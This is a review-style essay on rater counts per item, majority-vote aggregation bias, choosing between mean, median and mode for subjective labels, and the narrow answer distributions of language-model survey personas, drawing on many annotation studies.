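The rule of one rater per item has exceptions. If the researcher only cares about a fixed set of items and can have them all rated, the V/N term disappears, and any k gives the same accuracy for the same total number of ratings, as long as they are split evenly. New items may also cost money to collect, which favours more ratings per item. The formula assumes a different rater for every rating. If ten people supply all 3,000 ratings, their personal strictness adds an error that rating more comments can't remove.

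### Why studies of model comparison disagree

Developers often use human ratings to decide which of two AI systems is better. Published advice on how many raters to use per item ranges from one to a hundred. Much of the disagreement arises because some comparisons depend on averages over many items and others on the opinion about each item.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rater per item. The study compared 15 machine translation systems for English–German and 13 for English–Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, a formula turned the errors into a score, and the systems' average scores determined their ranking. Three translators rated every translation of 181 documents, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments.

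The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured a study's stability as the probability that a repeat study would preserve the direction of every statistically significant difference found in the original. With the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The variance formula predicts this, because ranking by average score compares dataset means.

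Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same person, so that a harsh rater is harsh on every system. This helps explain why one rater can be enough. For English–German, it roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. They caution that their raters were experts and that they had at most three ratings per item, so they could not test large panels. Dorner and Hardt (2026) also find that labeling more items can be better than repeating labels when the budget is large enough, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that this holds only under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

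Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to seven datasets, most of them about toxic, hateful or offensive language, and used it to generate ratings for panels of any size. In each simulation, an ideal model answers with the same distribution as the human raters. A worse model does the same, except that its average answer on each item is shifted up or down by a random amount. The study examines how many ratings are needed to tell the two models apart with a significance test.

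With shifts of up to 0.1, this took between 2,000 and 100,000 ratings when the score was the mean absolute error. That score measures how far the model's average answer is from the raters' average on each item. A panel of 100 gave the strongest result on six of the seven datasets, and a panel of ten did on the seventh. Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

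The upward and downward shifts roughly cancel across the dataset, so the worse model's overall average is about right. Its errors show up only when its scores are compared with human opinion on individual items, and with one rater per item, the scatter of individual answers hides a small shift. Riley and colleagues were ranking systems by average quality, which doesn't require accurate scores for individual items.

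The designs also differ in how many answers the models give. In Homan and colleagues' simulations, each model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, so larger panels also reduce the noise in the models' scores. Running the models more often, without hiring more raters, would therefore provide some of the benefit that Homan and colleagues attribute to more responses.

They add that counting the items on which one model is closer to the raters ("wins") favours using more items, because a small change in the ratings rarely changes which model is closer. Their results support this only in part. With shifts of up to 0.1, the best panel size for wins is still 100 raters on six of the seven datasets. It drops to between 1 and 50 raters when the shifts are twice as large and the models are easier to tell apart.

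In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for categorical labels, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and panels of 1 to 500 raters per item. Among the metrics they compared, accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters', while total variation compares the shares of every answer. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the two models at one of the noise levels tested, and the panel size that gave the strongest result at that budget. The number of items is the budget divided by the panel size.

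| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item (about 8 items) |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item (about 6 items) |
| D3code, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item (about 7 items) |
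| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item (about 6 items) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item (5 items) | 250 ratings, 240 per item (about 1 item) |

With majority voting, larger panels make accuracy less useful for distinguishing the models. The noisier model's most common answer comes to match the raters' most common answer, so it scores almost as well as the ideal model. In simulations based on the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item. With 250 ratings on each of ten items, it had the higher accuracy only 23% of the time, and presumably tied in many of the other cases.

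Based on these results, Korn and Welty recommend collecting more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and more raters, often more than ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters. The direction of this advice makes sense, but the designs in the table's last column are unsuitable for a real benchmark. Eight comments can't represent the variety of things people post, and a single item is far too few for a test. These designs succeed because the simulated model is worse in the same way everywhere, whereas a real model may fail on a few kinds of comment that a tiny sample would miss. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic used. Confidence intervals for total variation were generally narrowest with one to ten raters per item, even though the significance tests favoured far more.

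All these simulations also treat ratings of different items as independent. In practice, one person rates many items and may be strict throughout. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With a budget of 1,000 ratings and a metric that compares the shares of each answer, the best panel size was 40 raters when the resampling ignored raters' identities and 100 when it preserved them. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. Preserving the batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

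This study also weakens the rule that accuracy calls for more items and few raters. On DICES, the best panel for accuracy had 40 raters at a budget of 5,000, while *Forest vs Tree* found that one rater was best at a budget of 1,000. The two studies add noise to the worse model in different ways, which may explain some of the difference. Results for large panels on the toxicity data deserve particular caution because most of its comments have only five ratings. For those comments, a simulated panel of 20 repeats the answers of the same five people, so it can't include an opinion that none of them held.

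### Measuring the disagreement itself

Measuring how divided people are about each item requires more raters than finding the most popular answer. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this with 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew panels of 3 to 100 judgements per pair, trained language models on the resulting soft labels, and compared the models' predictions on new pairs with all 100 judgements of those pairs.

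About ten raters per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the overall shares of the answers. Identifying the items people disagree about most took roughly 20 to 50 raters per item. Kohli's explanation is that matching the overall shares depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few raters can estimate fairly well. Ranking items by disagreement also depends on the shares of the rarer answers, which small panels estimate badly. Kohli expects the exact numbers of raters needed to differ in other settings.

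Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough to measure polarization and trace it to groups of raters, such as men and women. Their measure of polarization is zero if the ratings on a scale form a single peak, and approaches 1 if there is a separate peak almost as high as the main one. Yes/no labels can't show this kind of polarization, because a histogram with only two adjacent bars can't have two separate peaks.

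To test how the number of raters affects estimates of polarization, one study repeatedly drew random panels of different sizes from four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, and recorded how much the estimates varied. The estimates became more stable as panels grew, but the gains were small after about 20 raters. Some variation remained even in very large panels.

The figure of 20 is a judgement about where a smooth curve becomes flat enough. It is based almost entirely on the two DICES datasets, the only ones in the study with dozens of raters per item. Most DICES items show little polarization, so more divisive material might need larger panels. The measure also needs at least three raters from each group, and a random panel of 20 will often include fewer than three from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Still, 20 is far more than the three to five raters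 that most datasets provide. In the datasets with only five or six raters per item, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found comments whose polarization remained no matter how they grouped the raters.

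## When the population is reduced to its most common answer

Asking everyone in a population removes sampling error but not aggregation bias. The majority vote labels a comment toxic whether 51% or 99% of people would call it toxic.

### What a majority vote converges to

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that a vote converges to the most common answer as the number of votes grows, however many answers are possible. They take votes over an AI model's answers to the same question about one chart drawn in several styles. The proof also covers randomly drawn raters, because it only requires independent answers from a fixed distribution in which one answer is more common than any other.

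As more raters join a panel, the share choosing each answer approaches that answer's share of the population. Once the panel is large enough, the most common answer in the population therefore wins the vote, and it keeps winning as more raters join.

When opinion is close to evenly split, the minority answer can win by chance even in a large panel. If 49% of the population holds the minority view, a panel needs about 6,800 raters to return the majority's answer 95% of the time. If the population splits exactly in half, both answers remain equally likely to win no matter how many raters are added.

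Once the label has settled, its error equals the minority's share, which is 49 percentage points for the comment at 51% and 1 point for the comment at 99%. These errors can hide large differences between forums. If 49% of people object to each comment in one forum and 1% do in another, majority voting with enough raters labels both forums 0% toxic.

Majority voting also distorts change over time. If opposition to a comment grows from 10% to 49% over several years, the majority label stays the same, but a further rise to 51% reverses it.

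### Which question each summary answers

The mean, the median and the mode can each be the best summary, depending on how we penalise mistakes. Imagine having to guess the answer of a randomly chosen person, with a penalty (a "loss") for missing. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, give the standard matches:

- **Squared loss** is the squared distance between the guess and the person's answer. The mean minimises it, because the average penalty equals the variance of the answers plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean.
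- **Absolute loss** is the plain distance. The median minimises it. Moving a guess upwards brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone below it, so moving helps until half the population is on each side.
- **0–1 loss** is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, however near the miss. The mode minimises it for answers from a fixed list, because it is right for the largest number of people.

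The mode, median and mean differ if, on a scale from 1 ("not at all toxic") to 5 ("extremely toxic"), 35% of the population would choose 1, 10% would choose 2, 10% would choose 3, 20% would choose 4 and 25% would choose 5. The mode is 1. The median is 3, because the running total passes one half there. The mean is 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.9.

| Guess | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average 0–1 loss |
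|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode) | 6.30 | 1.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 (median) | 2.70 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 2.9 (mean) | 2.69 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

The mean never matches anyone's answer exactly, so it has the worst possible 0–1 loss. The mode matches more people's answers than any other guess, but it is far from most of the answers it doesn't match.

With yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0, the median and the mode coincide. If 30% of people answer yes (p = 0.3), a guess of 0 matches 70% of people. A guess of 0.3 matches nobody but has a lower expected squared loss, 0.21 against 0.30. Majority voting is therefore a good way to find the single answer most likely to match a random person's.

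The mode also depends on how the survey designer divides the scale. In the five-point example, the modal label is "not at all toxic", although 65% of people see at least some toxicity. If the designer merges 4 and 5 into one option, that option wins by 45% to 35%, and the label moves to the other end of the scale even though no one's opinion has changed. If the merged option counts as 4.5, the mean only falls from 2.9 to 2.88.

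On a continuous scale, the mode is even harder to estimate. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler prove that no loss function makes the mode the best guess for every continuous distribution, even among those with a single smooth peak. The mode is hard to estimate partly because a tiny change in a nearly flat distribution can move its peak a long way.

The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the steps of the scale as equal. Nobody knows whether the difference between 1 and 2 on a toxicity scale is as large as the difference between 4 and 5. The median requires only that the answers can be ranked, and the mode can be used even when they can't.

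### A test on truthfulness ratings

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) compared the three summaries on real ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the truthfulness of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers rated each statement on each of three scales: one with three levels, one with six levels, and a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers combined each set of ten ratings and compared the results with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

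The mean agreed best with the experts. The median did worse, and with the mode, false statements often came out as true, an error that the researchers did not see with the mean. They use two imaginary statements to illustrate the information that the mode and median lose. Six workers call the first statement "false" and four choose the lowest level, an outright lie. Six also call the second one "false", but the other four call it "true". The mode and the median are "false" for both statements, but if the six levels are numbered from 0 to 5, the means are 0.6 and 2.6.

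Roitero and colleagues concede that averaging such ratings isn't strictly valid, because the levels may not be evenly spaced. They average them anyway because, they say, it often works better in practice. On the slider, 35% of the scores were multiples of 10, and 23% were 0, 50 or 100, so the most common value would partly reflect a preference for round numbers.

The study supports using the mean over the mode, but its evidence is indirect for public opinion. The benchmark was expert judgement on matters of fact, whereas subjective labels have no expert answer. The comparison of the summaries also relies on charts rather than a single error figure for each, and the workers agreed very little with one another. Still, the study shows that the ratings a mode ignores can contain useful information.

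### Winners with little support

With five possible answers, one can win with the support of just over 20% of the population, and real survey questions often have no strong winner. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey results covering 2,088 questions and 131 countries. In 56.8% of the 28,763 combinations of question and country, no answer had more than 60% support. This threshold counts a public as divided even when 58% agree, but 46.3% of the combinations also had no answer above 55%.

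In one of the questions, people in Pakistan were asked whether protecting the environment should come first even if it slows growth and causes job losses. About 30% completely agreed, 30% mostly agreed, 23% mostly disagreed and 16% completely disagreed. The two most common answers are practically tied, and whichever is taken as the majority vote, about 70% of respondents chose something else.

A small sample usually makes the top answer look more popular than it is. With a single rater, for example, its share is always 100%. Khanbayov and Kurban trace this overestimate to selection. The sample share of an answer fixed in advance is right on average, but the top answer is picked because it did best in the sample, so chance tends to have raised its share.

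They give an example with four answers whose true shares are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. On average, the share of raters who give the most common answer in the sample is 17 percentage points above the true top share with two raters, and still 4 points above it with eight. Two random raters agree 34% of the time, which makes the top share 100%, and otherwise it is 50%, so the average is 67%.

The exaggeration is larger when opinion is more dispersed. In panels of three drawn from the five-point example, the panel's most common answer has an average share of 56%, while the most common answer in the population has a share of 35%. In 40% of these panels, all three raters give different answers, so there is no majority.

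The winning share therefore tends to be too high when published as a measure of consensus. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend reporting the share of rater pairs who agree instead, which is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two random people agree, whatever the panel size. In the five-point example, this probability is 24.5%. It always lies between the square of the modal response's share and the share itself. To estimate the winning share itself without overstating it on average, a researcher can pick the winner using half of the raters and measure its support among the other half.

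### Language models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. They usually give the model a short description of a person, called a persona, and ask it to answer as that person would. The results often resemble those of a majority vote.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, taken from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The table shows support for the first position among real people and among personas run on GPT-6-sol, the study's main model.

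| First position | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% |
| Stricter penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 97% |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 12% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% |
| Childcare support before a better curriculum | 58% | 79% |
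| Tax benefits before cash support | 56% | 11% |
| Easier home loans before housing quotas for families | 53% | 98% |

The personas are off by 31 percentage points on average. A majority vote of the real population would put all eight figures at 100% and be off by 41 points, so even these poor simulations estimate the public's views more accurately than the vote would. On three of the questions, however, the personas favour the side that most people reject, which a vote of the whole population can't do.

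The gap between personas and people was no smaller when the personas received the original survey questions, which asked respondents to rank several options, so the two-way choice isn't the cause of the concentration. On housing, 98.8% of personas put dedicated housing supply among their top two options, compared with 33.7% of people. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people from the same group. Jang and colleagues found large gaps with all six models they tested.

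Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In each of 20 runs, 40 personas chose among several reactions to a scenario, and the most popular reaction received 69% of the choices on average. When Özkan asked the model directly how the population would divide, the top reaction received 36%. No real people answered these scenarios, so the comparison can't show which method is right. In a separate test based on a past national election, 88.0% of the simulated individuals chose the largest party, which had actually won 42.6% of the vote. Özkan attributes this gap to information missing from the survey, which didn't cover the loyalties to groups and candidates that decide many votes.

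Other work confirms that simulated opinion is too narrow, though the degree varies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes low variance and flattened group differences as consistent findings in the field. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured the spread of simulated answers in four datasets. The typical spread was 49–63% of the human one in three datasets and 99% in the fourth, which had only four usable questions. The simulated averages rose and fell with the human averages across questions, with a correlation of 0.77 in one dataset of 133 questions. Those models were replacing individuals' answers with something close to the average answer, which may not be the most common one.

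### Why simulated answers concentrate

A majority vote drops minority ratings that people gave, whereas simulated respondents often don't produce minority ratings at all. The Korean table's figures for the personas are already plain averages, so averaging instead of voting would not change them.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked for where the variety disappears. They built 14,000 personas, each from one real respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared each persona's answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own. Profiles explained 19% of the variation in the human answers. In the two models tested, profiles produced variation equal to 62% and 47% of the human total, roughly two and a half to three times as much. The models were answering as a typical person with that profile would, while real people with the same profile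 differ from one another.

Asking the same persona repeatedly added only 12% of the variation that real people show beyond what their profiles predict. Suchecki and Florès consider it plausible that training on human feedback narrows the answers, since earlier research found that it reduces the diversity of models' outputs, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models came much closer to the human results when asked for the distribution of answers in a group than when asked for single answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human results, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.011–0.023 for requests for a distribution and 0.056–0.090 for single answers. The models have therefore learned at least some of the population's missing variety, but the one-answer format hides it.

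Özkan found that when models gave a distribution directly, its spread was 26–37% larger than in the human data. These distributions also came close to the real election result, but that result was probably in the models' training data.

Wu and colleagues call it "majority-default collapse" when a model puts most of the probability on one answer even though the public is divided. Asked the Pakistani question directly, the model put 52% on "mostly agree", although only 30% of people had chosen it. Their method generates several viewpoints within each demographic group and averages the resulting distributions, which lowered the estimate to 32%. Using only one viewpoint per group worsened the results on the full set of questions more than any other change they tried. This fits Suchecki and Florès's explanation that most of the missing variety is among people with the same profile.

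### When the mean misleads too

The mean can also hide how people feel, especially if they are split into camps. In the five-point example, the mean of 2.9 suggests a mildly toxic comment, but only 10% of people chose the middle of the scale, while 60% chose one of the two ends. A comment that 90% of people rated 3 and 10% rated 2 would have the same mean, although hardly anyone would disagree about it.

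*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical case of this in a simulation of Korean shoppers buying instant noodles. Some models matched the average human purchase well but matched the distribution of purchases worse than a baseline that used the same pooled human distribution for every experimental condition. A researcher who checked only the averages would have overrated those models.

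This is a good reason not to report the mean alone, but it isn't a reason to report the mode instead. In the five-point example, the mode reflects only the 35% who see no toxicity and leaves out the 45% who chose 4 or 5. The mean at least reflects both groups. It is also the right number for some purposes even when opinion is divided, such as comparing the total offence caused by two comments. If their audiences are equally large and the scale measures offence in equal steps, the comment with the higher mean causes more.

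When the division itself is of interest, it is best to report the full distribution, which takes only five percentages here. Frongillo and Kash (2018) note in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that any other summary can be calculated from it. A reader can work out the mean, median and mode from the five shares but cannot recover the shares from those three numbers.

If there is only room for two numbers, the variance is useful to report alongside the mean. Frongillo and Kash point out that it can be computed from two averages, those of the answers and of their squares. In the five-point example, these are 2.9 and 11.1, so the variance is 11.1 − 2.9² = 2.69. For the comment that nearly everyone rated 3, it is 0.09. We can tell from the variances that people disagree much more about the first comment, but not where on the scale the opposing groups are.

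## Whose ratings are outvoted in real datasets

If a group makes up 10% of the raters, a randomly drawn panel of three has no member of the group on 72.9% of items, exactly one on 24.3%, and a majority from the group on only 2.8%. If all its members would call a comment toxic and nobody else would, the true share is 0.10, but the expected majority-vote label is 0.028 with panels of three and 0.009 with panels of five.

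The bias is the same for any comment with p = 0.1, because the formula doesn't depend on who says yes. If a different tenth of the population objected to each comment, the expected label would still be 0.028, but everyone would be outvoted sometimes, instead of the same people being outvoted nearly every time. A study can therefore show that voting overrules one group more than another without showing anything about the population mean.

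### Two meanings of "minority"

"Minority" can mean the people who hold the less popular opinion about one item, or a social group that is smaller than others. Critics of majority voting often mean the second. Munir and colleagues, for example, argue that treating disagreement as noise erases people's lived experience, especially that of marginalised groups.

When a small group sees things differently, its ratings can be outvoted more often than other people's even though most of the outvoted ratings come from outside the group. Suppose the group is a tenth of the population, and 60% of its members would call a comment toxic, compared with 30% of everyone else. The population mean is then 0.33. With panels of three, majority voting discards 31% of the group's ratings and 21% of other people's. But 86% of the discarded ratings come from outside the group, and so do 82% of the people who find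 the comment toxic.

### Agreement with the majority label

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters' labels with the majority-vote labels in three datasets. In one, 18 people rated 27,665 posts for hate speech; in another, 1,481 people rated 14,071 texts for sentiment; and in the third, 82 people rated 58,011 texts for emotions. The datasets averaged between three and just over four ratings per item.

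Cohen's kappa was used to measure each rater's agreement with the majority vote, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the sentiment raters also had very low agreement with the vote. Even these scores are inflated, because each rater's own answer helps decide the label. If three people answer by tossing coins, each will match their majority 75% of the time, a kappa of 0.5.

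The comparison between social groups covers only the sentiment dataset. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Political moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) did not differ significantly, and neither did men and women.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Black rater would agree with the majority vote more than a random white rater would about 45% of the time. The significance test's degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 raters, but the dataset has 1,481. The test may have counted some people more than once, in which case the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

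Prabhakaran and colleagues measure lost representation. They don't compare the share of positive labels with the share of positive ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether voting moved the average sentiment up or down. A group's kappa could also be low because its members answered less consistently, rather than because they shared a different view.

### Sexism labels when the dissenters win

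Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, gave each post the least common label among those its raters chose. This reverses the majority label when raters split on a yes/no question and changes nothing when they all agree. They used two datasets about sexism. EDOS has posts from Gab and Reddit, with three ratings each from a pool of 19 people. The other has tweets, with five ratings each from a pool of 105.

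In EDOS, the majority vote labels 24.4% of posts sexist and the minority vote 27.9%. Pandya and colleagues don't report the average of all the ratings, but we can calculate it from these two figures because each post had three raters. On every split post, two raters chose the majority label and one chose the minority label, so the average is (2 × 24.4 + 27.9)/3, or about 25.6%. Majority voting therefore lowers the estimate by 1.2 percentage points, while using the minority vote would raise it by 2.3.

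For the tweets, the figures are 31.5% and 34.3%. One or two of the five raters can dissent, so the average can't be calculated exactly. If the dissenting groups are the same size on both sides, the average is 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points above the majority figure.

The differences are larger for specific kinds of sexism. EDOS sorts sexist posts into 11 categories, and Pandya and colleagues consider five of them, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, harder to recognise and often more harmful. These five account for 26.1% of the minority labels but only 10.9% of the majority labels and 12.0% of an expert's labels. This fits the bias formula, since voting removes the largest proportion of a category when few people choose it.

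I would not put much weight on the exact size of this effect, though.

For condescending explanations, this comparison gives 0.9% under the majority vote and 4.6% under the minority vote. The same paper's breakdown of its test data gives 3.3% and 4.1%.

Pandya and colleagues then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of tweet labels. The gap of 2.9 points in the labels grew to 12 points in BERT's predictions (31.5% sexist against 43.4%) and 20 points in RoBERTa's (28.3% against 48.6%). They interpret this as the models amplifying the bias in the labels. But reversing the label on every split tweet also makes the labels much harder to learn. BERT's F1 score, a measure of how well it reproduces the labels, fell from 83 to 69, so some of the extra "sexist" predictions may be mistakes.

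An expert reviewed 100 split posts from each dataset to find out whether the dissenters were careless, and found a reasonable justification for the dissent in 69% of the tweets and 76% of the EDOS posts. In EDOS, however, this was mostly because several categories fitted the same post. For example, two raters who agree completely that a post is both dehumanising and full of slurs can still pick different categories.

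In this study, "minority voices" are the less popular answers on individual posts. A footnote states that the study makes no claim about the raters' social groups.

### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where raters disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, about half. On 405 of those posts (42.6%), every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive". In the hate dataset of Salminen and colleagues, 72% of three-person panels disagreed.

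Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between hate and offence, but the concentration is moderate. Of the split posts, 57% have at least one vote for "normal", so the other 43% are split only between hateful and offensive. An even spread across the three pairs of labels would put a third of the split posts at that boundary. Panels split much more often on posts with an offensive majority label (68%) than on posts with a hateful (51%) or normal one (36%).

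The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps show whether they had read the same post differently. For each pair of raters, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. On the boundary posts, this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label.

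This is good evidence against careless reading as the main explanation, but weaker evidence against error in general, because a rater who misunderstood the definition of hate speech would probably highlight the same slur as everyone else. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a single dissent could still be a mistake. They also have no demographic data, so they can't say whether the dissenters belong to any particular group.

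A BERT model trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of split ones, and training on soft labels made no significant difference. Matching the majority label on split posts is hard, since a random member of the panel would do so on only 67% of them.

### How far voting moves the overall share

None of these studies was designed to measure aggregation bias, but their published counts allow a rough estimate. If HateXplain's hateful and offensive labels are merged into "harmful", the 405 posts split only between those two labels become unanimous. Among the other split posts, majority voting discards a lone "harmful" rating on 278 and a lone "normal" rating on 267, so the effects on the estimated mean nearly cancel.

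*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) provides a fourth comparison, with a sample of 22,360 comments, nearly all of which have five toxicity ratings.

| Dataset and question | Share by majority vote | Share of all ratings | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS: sexist? | 24.38% | 25.55% | −1.2 |
| Tweets: sexist? | 31.46% | about 32.0–32.6% | −0.6 to −1.1 |
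| HateXplain: hateful or offensive? | 59.36% | 59.55% | −0.2 |
| Orlikowski's sample: toxic? | 70.62% | 70.10% | +0.5 |

The shifts are small. Three of the four go in the expected direction, away from 50%, and the HateXplain shift is too small to distinguish from zero. If every comment in the last dataset had a p of 0.70, panels of five would label 84% of them toxic instead of 71%.

Individual labels can be inaccurate even when the overall shift is small. In HateXplain, the harmful-or-not label differs from the panel's average by a third on 545 of 1,924 posts. These errors nearly cancel because the averages for contested posts fall more evenly above and below one half than in the earlier Beta(1,3) example. The averages in the table describe only the raters, who may not resemble any wider population.

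### When the outvoted raters share a background

Every rater in DICES judged all 350 chatbot conversations, which makes the dataset useful for comparing groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used 104 DICES raters to test whether members of a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. White men did, by 26%, and Latina women did, by 20%. Asian women agreed with one another only about half as much as they agreed with everyone else, so they had no shared opinion for a vote to suppress.

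The panel's nine white men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters. They were one of the small groups with a distinctive opinion, though few people think of white men when they worry about minority voices.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) found that most demographic groups in the same dataset considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. Those objections disappear from the majority labels. But the analysis counts only disagreements in that direction, so it doesn't show the net effect on the share of conversations labeled unsafe.

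Most disagreement, however, is between people of the same background. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed DICES and two datasets about offensive language. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same item. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

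Those figures are compatible with sizeable differences between groups. In the example at the start of this section, a 30-point gap between a small group and everyone else explains less than 4% of the variation. For two groups of equal size, the difference in agreement is the square of the gap between their yes shares, so a difference of 3.1 points corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 points. Gaps of that size matter to anyone estimating a group's opinion, even though they are little help in predicting how any one member will vote.

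Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict the ratings of 5,002 individuals. Adding the raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve the predictions, and grouping raters by these traits worked no better than grouping them at random. The models already had a separate component for each rater, though, so the result mainly shows that demographics add little once you know how a person has rated other comments.

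Demographics are more useful for predicting the ratings of an unfamiliar rater. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same toxicity ratings in *When the Majority is Wrong*, and adding demographic details reduced their model's typical error from 0.88 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the raters' attitudes to and experiences of online content instead gave the same improvement, and using both reduced the error to 0.69. Some of the people who are outvoted therefore share an attitude, such as thinking that toxic comments are a serious problem, more than they share a social group.

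Members of a small group are most likely to be outvoted when a comment targets that group. *When the Majority is Wrong* argues that they often differ from the majority and may know more about the harm, but make up only a small part of the panel. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that raters' group membership seems to affect their ratings most when the content concerns their own identity, as with gay raters and homophobic comments.

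Who is outvoted can also depend on the wording of a comment. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found no overall demographic effects in two large datasets after accounting for how strict each rater was in general. In one dataset, however, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Older raters could therefore be in the minority on a comment with a slur and in the majority on another comment.

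Differences between regions can be much larger. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that men and women did not differ significantly in labelling tweets as sexist, but raters in Africa had only 0.06 times the reference group's odds of applying that label. If a dataset pools raters from several continents, majority voting may well overrule the same region repeatedly.

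### Simulating a small group with its own opinion

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, ran a simulation in which the two meanings coincide by design. It had 150 raters, 20% of them in a smaller group, and 500 yes/no items with five ratings each. On some items, which they call divisive, the two groups held opposite opinions, and on the others everyone agreed. Each rater also gave a certain share of random answers, or spam.

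As the share of divisive items rose, the majority vote matched the smaller group's opinion less often but remained accurate for the larger group. Without spam, the majority vote of five raters matches the smaller group's answer on only 5.8% of divisive items. Adding raters lowers this share further, to 0.4% with 15 raters.

The paper's method, NUTMEG, estimates how reliable each rater is and gives each group its own label for every item. It recovered most of both groups' opinions. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% reduced its accuracy for the smaller group by about 4%.

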